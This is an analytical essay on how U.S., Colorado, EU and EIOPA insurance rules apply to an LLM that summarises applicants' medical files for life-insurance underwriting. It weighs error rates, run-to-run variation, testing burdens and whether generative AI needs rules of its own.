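Suppose a life insurer receives 10,000 applications a year, many with long medical files. An LLM turns each file into a one-page summary, and an underwriter reads the summary and chooses a risk class, which determines the premium. If 1% of the summaries contain a serious error and underwriters catch 80% of those errors, 20 applicants a year will get a decision based on a wrong summary. One of them might pay a higher premium because the LLM mentioned his diabetes test but left out that the result was negative.

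Under the NAIC's bulletin, this use of AI supports a pricing decision, so the insurer should include the tool in its written programme, test it, check the vendor and protect the medical data. The bulletin also gives a legal reason to measure variation, because decisions must not be inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious or unfairly discriminatory. Suppose the insurer runs 500 old files through the LLM twice, and the underwriter's risk class changes for 15 of them. At that rate, the premiums of about 300 of the 10,000 applicants would depend on which summary the underwriter happened to see. A regulator could fairly call that arbitrary. Two underwriters reading the same complete file will also sometimes disagree, so the insurer should measure how often they do for comparison.

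The draft examination questionnaire is less clear. It counts a model as having a direct consumer impact if it automates a decision, or augments one by suggesting an answer or advising the person who decides. A system that provides information without suggesting a decision is only "support". On a literal reading, an LLM's plain summary is support and stays out of the consumer-impact columns, but it becomes augmentation if the LLM adds "consider a higher premium". An insurer could take the tool out of those columns by deleting that line, even though the underwriter would rely on the rest of the summary just as much.

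The tool would still appear in the overall count of AI systems, and an examiner could ask about it. Imsirovic used almost this example in August, when he said that a reviewer needs enough information, time and authority to question what AI extracts from medical records for underwriting. An underwriter who sees only the summary doesn't have enough information, because the summary doesn't show what the LLM left out.

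Colorado's regulation probably doesn't apply if the LLM reads only the applicant's medical file, which life insurers have used for generations. It would apply if the insurer added outside data such as shopping habits. Coverage therefore depends on the type of data, even when the technology is new. This makes sense for a rule against discrimination, but it leaves the LLM's mistakes in reading medical files to other laws.

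In the EU, the insurer might argue that the summary is only preparation for the underwriter's assessment. The AI Act exempts some preparatory tasks from the high-risk rules, but not if the system profiles people, and profiling includes automated evaluation of someone's health. An LLM that picks out the health facts that matter for an applicant's premium is probably profiling, so the insurer would be wise to treat the tool as high-risk.

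An actuary might later use the same summaries to study death rates among past customers. The AI Act's pricing category doesn't clearly cover that study, since the study sets nobody's premium, but EIOPA's opinion still does. In the United States, the bulletin would apply if the study supported future prices, and the examination questionnaire might apply if the study materially changed the reserves. The same errors could affect both uses, so the insurer would save work by testing the summaries once to the stricter standard.

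### Whether generative AI needs rules of its own

In May 2025 the NAIC's working group asked whether it should write a model law on AI. Insurers and trade groups replied that existing frameworks already covered AI, according to Mondaq's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group*. An insurer that unfairly overcharges a customer because of an LLM's mistake breaks the same law as if an employee had made the mistake. In March 2026 David Snyder of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, a trade group, praised the bulletin for relying on established standards and urged regulators to keep relying on them.

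General principles also stay useful longer than technical rules. In 2023, a regulator who wanted consistent outputs might have required insurers to set an LLM's temperature to zero, but some later models don't allow that setting.

The industry's other objection is the burden of complying. Hilton (2025) reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups heavily criticised the examination questionnaire before the pilot. They complained that states could choose whether to take part but the insurers those states selected could not. A comment letter published by the NAIC called the questionnaire's section on data overly burdensome and asked for its removal, but the section was still in the August 2026 draft. The burden is proportionately greater for small insurers, which have fewer people to fill in such forms.

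Consumer advocates think the regulators have asked for too little. Hilton (2025), in *Switching Sides*, reported their complaint that the NAIC's work on AI was "devoid of any guidance". This is an exaggeration, since the bulletin lists many things to document, but it is a fair criticism of the bulletin's guidance on testing. An insurer could report that it had validated its LLM whether it had tested it on one medical file or 300.

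Imsirovic's presentation supports the advocates on the main technical point. He described generative AI as a different governance problem from predictive models because its output is less predictable and may be harder to explain. He wanted to know whether an insurer tests again when a vendor updates the model and whether it reviews the output more closely when the stakes are higher. But he also thought the type of AI is a poor guide to how much is at stake, so a separate rulebook for every LLM would cover many harmless uses.

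The industry has the better argument about liability, because existing law is clear enough that the insurer is responsible for a premium based on a bad summary. But it is much less clear what testing an examiner should accept as adequate, so the advocates have the better argument about evidence. Regulators could fix this without a new law by asking insurers questions that would still apply to later models: how many different cases they tested, what they counted as a serious error, how often results changed between runs, and which model version they used.

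In early December 2026, Connecticut proposed going beyond questions to ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims. Insurers would also need a way to halt unauthorised AI actions (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). Ongoing testing would suit an LLM whose vendor keeps updating it. But underwriting and claims are decisions about customers, so the rule would probably not cover a reserve memorandum drafted by the same LLM.
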